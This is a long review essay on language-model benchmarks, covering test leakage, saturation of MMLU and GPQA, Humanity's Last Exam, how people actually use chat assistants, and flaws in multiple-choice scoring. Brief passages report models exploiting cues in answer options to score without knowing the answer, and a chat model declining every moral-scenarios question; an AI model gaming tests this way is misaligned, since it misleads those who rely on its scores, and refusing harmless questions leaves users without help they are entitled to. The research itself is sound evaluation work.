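*Challenging Human-Level Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes leaks between training and test data as a growing problem. Testers have responded without waiting for proof. The article's examples include Vals AI, a testing company that wrote its own private questions on finance and law, and the data company Scale AI, which built leaderboards on unpublished tests. Private questions are harder to leak, but outsiders can't check them for errors as Gema and colleagues did with MMLU.

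### From 43.9% to over 90%

MMLU scores climbed quickly after GPT-3, and by mid-2024 several competing models scored around 88%, slightly above GPT-4. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that leading models score above 90%, higher than the estimated score for experts.

MMLU has 14,079 questions, so the statistical uncertainty on a score near 90% is only about a quarter of a point, and a one-point difference between two models is probably not luck. But that difference is much smaller than the 6.5% of questions with errors, and smaller than the differences that a change of scoring method can cause. MMLU still separates weak models from strong ones. A new small model that scores 30% lacks knowledge that better models have, or can't handle the format. Among leading models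 the test is saturated, and a score of 91% instead of 90% gives a buyer no good reason to prefer one assistant to another.

Researchers responded with harder exams. MMLU-Pro (2024) has about 12,000 questions that require more reasoning and offer up to ten options instead of four, which lowers the expected score from blind guessing to 10% on questions with all ten. Models reached high scores on it sooner than they had on MMLU. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page on the benchmark-tracking site Codesota, lists the top models at about 91% on MMLU-Pro.

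GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level science questions written by people who have doctorates or are working towards one. Each question can take a specialist more than half an hour. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 93.18% in a run by Vals AI, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, another DeepLearning.AI article. jc-aiwiki, a personal wiki, lists Anthropic's own figure as 94.1%, with the label "saturated". The difference between the two results is not significant, because one question is worth half a point and the statistical uncertainty at this level is about 1.7 points.

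The Vals AI score also shows how much an exam result can depend on decisions unrelated to knowledge. Fable 5 has safeguards that block some questions in biology and other sensitive fields. Vals AI passed the blocked questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and counted its answers. When Vals AI instead counted each refusal as a failure, the GPQA score fell steeply. Which score is right depends on the purpose. The higher score is closer to what a customer gets with the substitute model switched on, while the lower one is closer to what a biology student would get without it.

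### Humanity's Last Exam

Dan Hendrycks, who led the work on MMLU, also worked on its best-known successor, Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). The Center for AI Safety, which he directs, released it with Scale AI in January 2025. Specialists around the world wrote its 2,500 questions, about two-fifths of which are on mathematics. One question is how many paired tendons a certain small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Only about a quarter of the questions are multiple choice. For the rest, a model has to produce a short answer that matches the key.

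The makers first tried each question on leading models and kept it only if they failed or, on multiple-choice questions, did worse than guessing. Human reviewers then checked the remaining questions. The model filter guaranteed low scores at the start, but a question with a wrong answer key passes it easily, because a model that answers correctly is counted as having failed. Reviewers then have to catch any such errors in questions that few people in the world can answer.

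Some errors remained in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that around 30% of the answers to its text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the exam's makers partly confirmed this. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presented a checked and revised version, and in September 2026 the makers released their own selection of 1,000 questions, HLE-Diamond.

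Scores on the full exam have risen steadily. In a comparison of developers' figures by R&D World (2026), Claude Mythos 5 scored 59.0% without tools such as web search, compared with 49.8% for Opus 4.8 and 41.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. By September, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 60.9% without tools and 65.0% with them, according to a summary of Anthropic's results by the software company Vellum. On HLE-Diamond, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 80.2%, GPT-6.2 Astra 72.2%, Gemini 4 Neon 71.3% and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max 44.9%. The two versions have different questions, so their scores are not comparable. But the 35-point spread on HLE-Diamond means that it can still distinguish between these models, which MMLU no longer can.

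### Which exams developers still report

MMLU has largely dropped out of the newest results. The capabilities chapter of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the technical report that accompanied their release in September, has no heading for MMLU, MMLU-Pro or GPQA. It has one for HLE under "agentic search", meaning tasks in which the model looks things up for itself. An appendix contains a blocklist for HLE, presumably of web pages where the model might find the answers. Search creates a new way for a test to leak, because a model can find answers during the exam that it never saw in training.

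MMLU still appears in that chapter in another form. Under multilingual performance, Anthropic lists GMMLU, a version of MMLU in many languages, and MILU, a similar exam for Indian languages. This is a sensible use for an old test. Once a model scores over 90% in English, the test can still show how much worse it does on the same material in Yoruba or Bengali.

Independent testers have also moved away from the older exams. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that combines several benchmarks into a single index, still included GPQA in June. By November, the index had nine tests, including HLE-Diamond but none of the three older exams (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*).

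Most of the tests that have replaced them involve practical work. In *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026), the results that stand out from Anthropic's November launch are for coding, office tasks, cybersecurity and protein design. One coding test checks whether a change to a program is good enough for a real project to accept. That is very different from answering a multiple-choice question, and also from having a conversation about mortgage rates or a stalled career.

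## Do people ask assistants the kind of question these tests contain?

While GLUE and SuperGLUE were still the standard tests, critics argued that they used the wrong kind of task. *TuringAdvice* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2020) was designed to test whether a model could use language to help someone with a real problem. Models replied to 200 recent requests for advice from Reddit. Because advice rarely has one correct answer, crowd workers compared each reply with the advice that Reddit users had rated highest, without knowing which was which, and chose the more helpful one.

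Google's T5 was then the top model on both GLUE and SuperGLUE. After extra training on 600,000 pieces of Reddit advice, it still won only 14.5% of the comparisons. GPT-3, which had no such training, won 4%. The standard was high, since even the second-best advice from Reddit won only 41%. But some of T5's mistakes were basic. In one case, a student who panicked around dead animals had to dissect one for class, and her teacher had refused to give her another assignment. T5, which scored better than people on several reading-comprehension tests, replied as if the student were asking the teacher to do the project.

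Zellers and colleagues thought that tests with few possible answers might encourage shallow reading. If *Y* is the correct label and *A* is what a model extracts from the text, then *I(A; Y) ≤ H(Y)*, so *A* can't provide more information about the label than the label contains. That is one bit for two equally common labels and two bits for four. Training on such labels does little to make a model represent anything that doesn't help predict them, such as who is asking whom for what. But the limit applies only to single questions, and answering MMLU's thousands of questions correctly takes a great deal of knowledge.

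Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, defended fixed test sets but wanted better ones, with reliable labels, enough hard items to separate good models, and coverage of the full range of language in the chosen domain. They doubted that collecting real questions would be enough, because people ask a product only what they think it can do, a problem that also affects every study of chat logs.

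*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) objects mainly to calling such tests "general". Its title comes from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything. The paper argues that a test of general language understanding should draw its tasks from a theory of what understanding involves, and it calls the tasks actually used "samples of convenience". SuperGLUE fits that description fairly well, since its makers chose tasks largely for their difficulty, format and ease of scoring.

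### What OpenAI's customers asked for

In their 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had records of what people actually asked a model to do. The prompts came from the Playground, a web page where OpenAI's customers could type requests directly to a model. Contractors sorted them by purpose:

| Purpose | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Generation, such as writing a story | 45.6% |
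| Open question answering | 12.4% |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% |
| Chat | 8.4% |
| Rewriting | 6.6% |
| Summarisation | 4.2% |
| Classification | 3.5% |
| Other | 3.5% |
| Closed question answering, from text in the prompt | 2.6% |
| Extracting information | 1.9% |

Generation and brainstorming made up about 57%, while classification and both kinds of question answering made up about 18%. GLUE falls almost entirely under classification, and MMLU is closer to open question answering.

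These customers weren't representative of the public. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted people from a waiting list that had started with its own employees. Over 96% of the data was in English. The researchers also left out prompts from customers' finished products and kept at most 200 from any one user.

"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" tested whether public language datasets could teach a model to handle the requests users send to a language model. It fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two collections, T0 and FLAN, which turn existing language datasets into written instructions. Contractors compared replies from these two models, and from InstructGPT, with those of a baseline, a GPT-3 fine-tuned on replies that contractors had written. They preferred InstructGPT to the baseline 73.4% of the time, the FLAN version 29.8% of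 the time and the T0 version 26.8% of the time. In direct comparisons, they preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time.

InstructGPT was also trained on contractors' preferences, so the choice of examples doesn't fully explain its lead. The baseline is a fairer comparison for FLAN and T0, because all three models only imitated example replies. The baseline still beat both easily, but unlike them, it had learned from prompts like those in the test, though from different customers.

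The experiment shows that public datasets were poor training material for these requests. It supports the criticism of benchmarks only indirectly, because poor training material can still make a useful test. Practicing on past exam papers might prepare someone badly for a job, yet the exam could still pick out good candidates.

### The alignment tax

Training InstructGPT on contractors' preferences also lowered its scores on some public tests. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax", a loss of performance that comes from training a model to do what people want. They worried that a large loss would give developers a reason to prefer models without such training. To reduce the loss, they mixed some of GPT-3's original text-prediction training into the preference training. The table gives the largest models' scores when the prompt contained no solved examples.

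| Test | GPT-3 | Preference training only | With text prediction mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD: answer questions about a passage | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP: count, compare or calculate from a passage | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| HellaSwag: choose the likeliest continuation | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

The mixture more than made up the loss on HellaSwag and recovered most of it on SQuAD, but helped little on DROP. When the prompt included solved examples, the mixed model matched GPT-3 on SQuAD and came within two points of it on DROP.

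Part of the loss may come from how the tests score answers. SQuAD and DROP use word-level F1, which rewards words shared with the gold answer and penalises extra ones. For a DROP question about which age group was the second largest, the gold answer is "25 to 44". "People aged 25 to 44 were the second largest group" is also correct but would score only about half marks. Wordiness can't explain the drop on HellaSwag, where the model only rates the given continuations.

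One version of InstructGPT scored 16 points higher than the other on SQuAD, a well-known benchmark. But contractors liked the two versions' replies to these requests about equally.

The tax had largely disappeared from OpenAI's exam results by the following year. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives average scores on multiple-choice exam questions of 73.7% for the base model and 74.0% after training on human feedback. Individual exam scores moved in both directions. The multiple-choice part of the LSAT, a law school admission test, rose from 67.0% to 72.0%, while SAT mathematics fell from 91.4% to 86.2%. The average exam score therefore measured almost nothing of what changed in a stage of training meant to make the model a better assistant.

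### How much of testing is multiple choice?

Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, compared the format of tests with that of real requests. By their count, multiple choice made up 32% of the tasks in HELM, Stanford's collection of language-model tests, 71% of those in GPT-4's report and 79% of those on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. They considered requests to judge something the closest match to multiple choice, and estimated that only 7.2% of requests in a set of ChatGPT conversations were of this kind.

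The benchmark percentages are hard to check because the paper doesn't list the tasks behind them. They also depend on what counts as a task. The paper notes that BIG-Bench, one collection on the Open LLM Leaderboard, contains 21 multiple-choice tasks, and counting these separately gives BIG-Bench a lot of influence over the result. The percentages are also shares of tasks, not of questions or of a leaderboard's final score. They range from 32% to 79% depending on the collection, but even the lowest is far above 7.2%.

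The 7.2% comes from *The Shifted and The Overlooked* (Ouyang, Wang and colleagues, 2023). Its lead author, Siru Ouyang of the University of Illinois, is a different person from Long Ouyang of OpenAI, who led the InstructGPT paper. The study used 94,145 samples from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had chosen to share. GPT-4 described the task in each sample, and the researchers grouped the descriptions. Three graduate students checked 100 samples and found none of the labels entirely wrong.

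Balepur and colleagues added two of the resulting groups, evaluation (4.3%) and comparison (2.9%), for a total of about 7%. Neither group is the same as multiple choice. In one evaluation request, for example, the user asks for a CV to be scored out of 100, with points for format and content. The request has no answer options and no gold answer. The share of requests that look like an MMLU item is therefore probably well below 7%.

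That comparison is about format, though, and a free-text question can still have one correct answer. Balepur and colleagues also cite a finding that 6.3% of requests in another collection asked for factual information. Such requests could cover the same material as MMLU without being multiple choice. Counting only requests with answer options greatly underestimates how often people need exam knowledge.

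Siru Ouyang and colleagues made a broader comparison between ShareGPT and 2,911 public language datasets. Question answering and text classification accounted for more than two-thirds of the datasets, while almost all the ShareGPT users wanted free-form text. Coding and writing help each made up about a fifth of the requests, and the rest included advice, design and planning. One user asked for a route from London to Nice by electric car, with charging stops and no more than five hours of driving a day. The comparison is uneven because each dataset counts once, however many researchers use it, but it shows that the public datasets had little to do with planning a trip.

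### What people ask now

In the largest of these studies, described in OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, the company's economists and David Deming of Harvard analysed 1.5 million conversations from ChatGPT's consumer plans. United Nations University's summary, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, reports that practical guidance was the most common topic, at about 29% of messages, including roughly 10% for tutoring. Writing had fallen from 36% to 24%, though it still made up 40% of messages about work. Information-seeking had risen from 14% to 24%.

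This growth weakens the claim that people rarely ask assistants factual questions. Information-seeking and tutoring make up about a third of ChatGPT use, and both need accurate knowledge. But much of that knowledge would never appear in an exam. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), which adopts OpenAI's categories, lists products to buy and recipes under information-seeking, alongside specific facts. A model that answers law questions well may still recommend unsuitable products.

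Claude's users had different priorities. *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* uses data from Anthropic, which matched more than four million prompts from its Claude website to tasks in a US database of occupations. The researchers took the 100 most common tasks, which made up just over half of all use, and decided by hand which abilities each required. Technical assistance was relevant to 65.1% of that use, reviewing work to 58.9%, generation to 25.5%, and information retrieval and summarisation to 16.6% each. The shares total more than 100% because a task could need several abilities.

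The researchers matched MMLU to information retrieval but found no widely used benchmark for reviewing work, such as correcting someone's homework or commenting on the tone of an email. This gap is more serious than the rarity of film-review labelling in chat logs, because it leaves a common use almost untested.

The different groups of users asked for quite different things:

| Users | Factual questions | Writing or generating text |
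|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Playground customers, paper published in 2022 | 15.0% | 45.6% |
| Visitors to a free research chatbot, 2023–24 | 6.3% | 61.9% |
| ChatGPT consumer plans, by mid-2025 | 24% | 24% |
| Claude website, most common work tasks | 16.6% | 25.5% |

The table can't show a trend because its categories are only roughly comparable. The Playground figure for questions combines open and closed question answering, and the Claude categories overlap. Still, no single mix of tasks could match all four groups, because a benchmark designed around the research chatbot would be mostly writing, while one designed around Claude would include a lot of technical work.

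### What logs cannot show

The research chatbot in the table comes from *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024). Users got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for permission to publish their conversations. The researchers collected about a million conversations, but the percentages come from a sample of 1,000, sorted by the opening message. For the 6.3% who asked factual questions, sampling error alone is about 1.5 percentage points either way. A DeBERTa model trained on GPT-4's labels did the sorting. Sorting requests into fixed categories is close to what GLUE tests, so such models are still useful, even if few chat users need the skill.

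A few heavy users can also distort the totals. *Trust No Bot* (2024) found that story-writing was the most common task in a random sample of WildChat, but that explanations came first when it controlled for users' IP addresses. *Clio* (2024), a study by Anthropic, found that many WildChat conversations were requests for Midjourney image prompts, and that people used Claude's website significantly differently.

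*How2Everything* (2026) applied OpenAI's categories to WildChat and found that personal writing and communication made up 4.0% of conversations, compared with 8.0% in ChatGPT. Public collections also cover some assistants far better than others. One analysis in *ShareChat* (2025) includes 101,989 conversations with ChatGPT but only 946 with Claude.

Companies' own data avoids some of these problems but has others. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study* notes that OpenAI's analysis covers only consumer plans and that, to protect users' privacy, software sorted the messages without any human reading them. Anthropic's prompt counts may exaggerate technical work, because a programmer might send many messages about one bug while a shop worker needs only one to draft an email.

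A log also records what someone asked but not whether the reply helped. It doesn't show, for example, whether the person driving to Nice followed the plan or whether the plan worked. People stop asking for things an assistant does badly, so its weaknesses can disappear from the logs. WildChat's first users had GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so their requests reflect what people expected of those models. The Australian study appeared in September 2026, but its data ends in July 2025.

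Even a perfect record of what people ask assistants wouldn't be enough to decide what belongs in a test. Questions about drug doses may be rare, but one wrong answer could do more harm than a hundred dull slogans. Test makers have reason to include some rare tasks where mistakes could do serious harm, and to leave out some common ones that every model handles well.

### Does exam knowledge underlie everything else?

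Defenders of MMLU can accept most of these figures and still argue that the test is relevant. An assistant needs knowledge to write an article, plan a trip or comment on a student's essay, so an exam could measure something all these tasks require. If so, the format would matter much less than the comparison with chat logs suggests.

Real conversations support part of this argument. *WildClaims* (2025) gives examples of factual claims in replies to requests that didn't ask for information. In one, a piece of creative writing mentions a 14th-century "Bushido code", a claim that needs checking. In another, the user wanted editing help, and the reply made claims about what some software could do. If researchers count only direct questions, they miss the knowledge that assistants need for other work. A model that does badly on a broad exam is likely to make factual mistakes in its stories and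 emails too.

But some tasks need knowledge that MMLU doesn't cover. One example request in *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* is for the current price of mangoes in Australia. A fixed exam from 2020 can't test that, and a model without access to recent information can't reliably answer it, even if it knows economics well. The drive to Nice likewise depends on which chargers are working and how far the car can go.

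Such tasks also require more than knowledge. T5 failed the student in the dissection class because it misidentified who needed help, not because it lacked facts about biology. A planner could have data on every road and charging station in France and still schedule seven hours of driving in one day when the user had set a limit of five.

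## What does choosing an answer test that writing one does not?

One MMLU-Pro question asks for the total change in entropy when 14 grams of nitrogen doubles in volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. The gas gains about 2.9 joules per kelvin and its surroundings lose the same amount, so the answer is zero. Chandak and colleagues gave the question to Google's Gemma 3 27B without any options. It calculated the change for the gas, left out the surroundings and answered 2.89. The ten options would have helped in two ways. None of them is 2.89, which would have indicated a mistake. Zero is also the only option without "J/K" after it, so it stands out even to someone who knows nothing about entropy.

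A model that writes its own answer receives only the question and has to produce one of the possible correct answers. For the nitrogen question, these include "zero", "0 J/K" and "no net change". A model taking a multiple-choice test receives the question, one correct answer and several wrong ones. It only has to tell the correct answer from the wrong ones, and it can get the mark by using any feature that separates them, even one that has nothing to do with the question.

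A program that could reliably tell whether any single answer was right could pass every multiple-choice test by checking the options one at a time. But a program that always picks the right option may not be able to judge a single answer, because it can rely on one of the options being right. Writing an answer gets easier as the number of acceptable answers grows. A request for a cat's name has thousands, but an exam question usually has one. Chandak and colleagues tested Alibaba's Qwen models on MMLU-Pro and on MATH, a set of competition problems. The multiple-choice scores suggested that models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had nearly mastered both, but even models with 32 billion parameters were right only about 60% of the time when they had to write their answers.

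### Answering without the question

To find out how much the options alone reveal about the answer, the same researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question. They trained it on each benchmark's training items, or on half of the test where there were none, and tested it on items it had not seen. Hypothesis-only classifiers exposed clues in GLUE's inference data in a similar way. The last column of the table corrects for guessing as was done for GPT-3's MMLU score, but uses each test's own chance level.

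| Test | Chance | Score from options alone | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |

MMLU-Pro's extra options made blind guessing less useful, but the score from options alone, corrected for guessing, rose from 19% to 34%. (The 34% is slightly too high because some questions have fewer than ten options, but not by enough to matter.) The score probably rose because GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra wrong options, which differ in small ways from the right answers. For example, in a biology question about which cell parts bacteria lack, the right option lists six parts and each of the others lists three.

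GoldenSwag is a cleaned-up version of HellaSwag, designed to have fewer questions that a model could answer from the options alone. A model prompted with only the options scores lower on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but a model trained to find patterns in the options scores higher.

In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) showed 27 models the answer options without the questions, and gave them no special training for the task. After correcting for chance, all but two models scored lower on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU. MMLU-Pro's ten options did make the answer harder to guess for models that hadn't been trained to look for these particular clues. But the clues are still there, and a developer could unintentionally teach a model to use them by training it on similar questions.

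### Do models use the shortcut when they can see the question?

A model that can guess answers from the options alone does not necessarily do so when it also sees the question. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested this with pairs of questions that share the same two options but have different answers. In one pair, the options are "the sun" and "rain", and the questions ask what some aerosols block to lower temperatures and what increases moisture. A model that ignores the questions will choose the same option both times and get one wrong.

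They extracted 820 such questions from six collections of common-sense questions and gave them to 12 models, including Llama 2 and Mistral models. The models' order hardly changed, although any model that ranked high because of the shortcut should have dropped. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.88 with five solved examples in the prompt and 0.91 with ten. Twelve models form 66 pairs, so only three or four pairs swapped places.

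This is good evidence that no model in the group relied on the shortcut much more than the others. It is weaker evidence that none of them used it, because the ranking would also have stayed the same if all twelve had gained about equally from it. Balepur and Rudinger expected the result to hold for MMLU too, where the options reveal less about the correct answer, but they didn't test that.

Later models seem to gain more from seeing the options. Raman and colleagues also gave their models the same questions with and without options. A model that scores 60% without options should score 70% with four options if it guesses blindly on the rest, and the researchers call any score above that exploitation. Nearly every model beat its predicted score, and models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher with options than without. Some of that gap may come from the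 grading, because a program compared the written answers with the key using fixed rules and could mark a correct answer wrong because of its wording. Raman and colleagues kept only questions whose answers the program could handle, which reduces the problem but probably doesn't remove it.

Models sometimes reason about the options rather than rely on superficial cues. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) hid the questions from 12 newer models, and all of them beat chance. GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions that mostly have four options. They then read the reasoning that some models wrote before answering. Given only "car engine", "refrigerator", "frying pan" and "glass bottle", Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. That was correct only by luck, since the hidden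 question was about a reaction that gives off heat. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, Gemini chose the glass bottle.

In other cases, a model guessed the question from the answer options. When it then answered correctly, its guess matched the real question 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU, compared with 9% and 13% when it answered wrongly. Reconstructing a question from four possible answers takes knowledge, unless the model remembered the question from its training, which the researchers couldn't rule out. They also treated the model's written reasoning as tentative evidence, because it may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Still, people talking to an assistant supply the question themselves, so they have little use for a model's ability to infer it from a list of options.

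### Checking a written answer against the key

Chandak and colleagues recommend a method called answer matching, which keeps the exam's questions and gold answers but removes the options:

1. Discard questions that make no sense without their options, such as "Which of the following is correct?", and questions with more than one right answer.
2. Give the model each remaining question and let it answer in its own words.
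3. Give a second model the question, the written answer and the gold answer, and ask whether the two answers mean the same thing.
4. Count the share of matches as the score.

The second model, or matcher, only has to recognize that 2.89 is not zero, which requires no understanding of entropy. A judge without the gold answer would have to solve the nitrogen problem.

To test the method, the researchers needed to know which answers were really correct. They began with the hardest problems in MATH, where a rule-based program can check whether two mathematical expressions are equal. Qwen2.5-7B answered the problems, and they compared several ways of grading it with the program's verdicts. Their measure was Scott's π, which corrects for agreement by chance:

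π = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ)/(1 − *P*ₑ)

*P*ₒ is the share of questions on which the two graders agree. *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, which is *m*² + (1 − *m*)², where *m* is the share of answers marked correct, averaged over the two graders. A π of 1 means perfect agreement, and a π of 0 means no more agreement than chance.

Suppose a model can answer 50 of 100 questions in its own words, and gets those 50 and 30 others right on a multiple-choice test. The two methods agree on 70 questions, but *m* is 0.65, so *P*ₑ is 0.545 and π is only 0.34. Cohen's κ, a better-known measure, would give 0.40. For the same raw agreement, κ rises as the two graders' pass rates move apart, which is why Chandak and colleagues preferred π.

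| How to grade answers on MATH | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) as matcher | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters) as matcher | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, without the gold answer | 0.72 |
| Model must accept the right option and reject each wrong one separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Most probable option, with no options in the prompt | 0.07 |

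A very small model that was given the gold answer graded far better than a model nearly 400 times its size that wasn't. Ordinary multiple choice did poorly, and in 85% of its errors it passed the model on a problem that the model couldn't solve without options. Judging each option separately gave about the right overall score, roughly 50% compared with 52% for answer matching, but its π of 0.43 means that it often passed and failed the model on the wrong problems.

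No program can check written answers to most questions in MMLU-Pro or GPQA Diamond, so two of the researchers graded about 800 replies for each benchmark by hand. They then kept the questions that both considered specific enough to have one clear answer: 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA Diamond. The best matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other. Judges without the gold answer did worse, and multiple choice did worse still. Because the human graders also worked from the gold answers, the experiment shows that a model can compare two answers reliably but not that the gold answers are right, and any mistakes in them carry over.

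Without answer options, the tested models' scores on GPQA Diamond fell by more than 20 points, and the best model reached only 60%. The rankings of 17 models also changed. On MMLU-Pro, the open models Gemma 3 27B and R1-Distill Llama 70B dropped considerably in rank, while proprietary chat models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to rise. Chandak and colleagues suggest that developers had tuned the proprietary models for conversation, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. If they are right, multiple-choice scores understate the benefit of the training that turns a base model into an assistant, as they did with LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B.

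Answer matching, in which a model compares a written answer with the key, is also affordable. Models tend to write longer replies when they see options, because they often solve the problem first and then go through the options if none matches their answer. Generating this extra text cost about as much as running a matcher, and sometimes more. Humanity's Last Exam already grades short answers by matching.

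The matcher has to be good. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) had GPT-4.1 mini answer MMLU questions without options and then choose the option closest to its own answer. It scored 81.6%, almost the same as its 81.8% on the ordinary test. When a simpler program matched the written answers to the options by shared wording and similarity of meaning, the score fell to 46.7%. Neither the 81.6% nor the 46.7% shows how often GPT-4.1 mini could write the correct answer, because the model got a second chance when it saw the options and the simpler program missed correct answers. In answer matching, the matcher compares the response only with the gold answer, so a near miss can't be marked correct just because the right option is the closest one. But a vague reply, or one that gives several answers, might still be accepted. Chandak and colleagues didn't test this, and they suggest also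 reporting multiple-choice scores as a check.

### Moving the options around

Reordering the answer options can change a model's score on a multiple-choice test. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran all of MMLU four times, with the correct answer always at A in the first run, B in the second, C in the third and D in the fourth. The table shows the gap in percentage points between each model's scores at its best and worst positions. "Reasoning" means the prompt asked the model to work through the question before answering.

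| Model | Direct answer, no examples | Direct answer, five examples | Reasoning, no examples | Reasoning, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

The smallest model's score fell 56.9 points when the correct answer moved from A to B. Large models' scores changed much less, but even a three-point gap is bigger than most differences between leading models on MMLU. Reasoning reduced the gap for most models, although GPT-5.2 had its largest gap when it reasoned after seeing five examples. DeepSeek-V3.2 had almost no gap in its thinking mode, in which it writes out long reasoning before it answers. The gap was often larger in languages other than English. With the same reasoning prompt, GPT-5.2's gap was 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese.

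Average accuracy can hide how often individual answers change, because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. Hanna and Feng moved each option through all four positions for 1,140 MMLU questions and counted the questions on which a model changed its answer. The share was 20% for GPT-4.1 mini, 23% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 31% for Qwen2.5-7B and 55% for Llama-3.1-8B. When they told Llama to reason first, its accuracy became almost equal across the four positions, but it still changed its answer on 53% of the questions. These are all small models, and some of the changes may be random variation between runs.

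Strong reasoning models are less sensitive to option order on at least one exam. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, shuffled the options on the US law school admission test for eight reasoning models and found no meaningful effect on performance. Most of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, answered about 97% to 99% of the larger question set correctly, which leaves few answers to change. On medical exams, *Medmarks* (2026) found that order could affect even frontier models. Grok 4 was more sensitive than its peers, and on one small test its scores varied more when the options were reordered than when it took the same test again.

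Newer models have replaced most of these models. But the results suggest that option order matters little for a large reasoning model taking an English exam, but can still distort scores for small models, for tests in other languages, and for models that must answer immediately.

### When the letter and the reply disagree

MMLU's original scoring counts only the most probable answer letter, but chat assistants often begin their replies with something else, such as "Sure". *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma et al., 2024) compared the most probable letter with the answer each chat model wrote.

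| Model | Letter and reply disagree | Accuracy by letter | Accuracy by reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 65.9% | 66.3% |

For the smallest of these models, the most probable letter differed from the answer in the written reply more often than it matched. Mixtral's two scores are almost equal even though the letter and the reply disagreed on one question in eleven, so similar average scores don't show that the two methods agree on individual questions. The letter method also gave Llama 2 7B Chat a score on MMLU's moral scenarios section, although the model declined every question in it. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers also varied less than letter probabilities when the researchers changed the prompt.

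This mismatch has mostly disappeared for leading assistants, because a reasoning model reasons before it answers and testers have to read what it finally writes. Telling such a model to reply with only a letter seems to do little harm, as long as it can reason first. In Ku's study, GPT-5 scored 98.8% on 1,037 LSAT questions with a simple prompt and 98.6% when told to give only the letter. The old method suits base models better and is still common for them.

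### Repairs borrowed from education

Balepur and colleagues criticize multiple-choice testing and argue that testers of language models have ignored a century of experience with testing students. They propose two new formats. In a constructed response, the model gives a short answer without seeing any options. Answer matching makes this possible on a large scale. In a justified choice, the model picks an option and explains why. In one of their examples, a model is asked what heat, light and sound are all forms of. It picks "fuel" but explains correctly that all three are forms of energy, so it could earn part of the mark. A model that picks the right option for a bad reason would lose part of the mark. People also ask assistants to explain things in ordinary use. But somebody has to grade the explanations, and a convincing explanation can be wrong.

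Negative marking would discourage guessing. A model loses points for a wrong answer but may decline to answer. With four options and a penalty of a third of a point, blind guessing earns zero points on average. If every model answers every question, the penalised score is the score corrected for guessing, so the ranking stays the same. The penalty changes the ranking only when some models skip questions. A heavier penalty makes skipping the better choice more often, which matches the preference of a user who would rather hear "I don't know" than a wrong drug dose.

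In probability scoring, the model rates its confidence in each option. This method would have heavily penalized GPT-3 for its 97.5% confidence in the wrong answer that human body cells contain 23 chromosomes. In elimination scoring, the model rules out options until it is no longer sure, and gets partial credit for those it rules out correctly.

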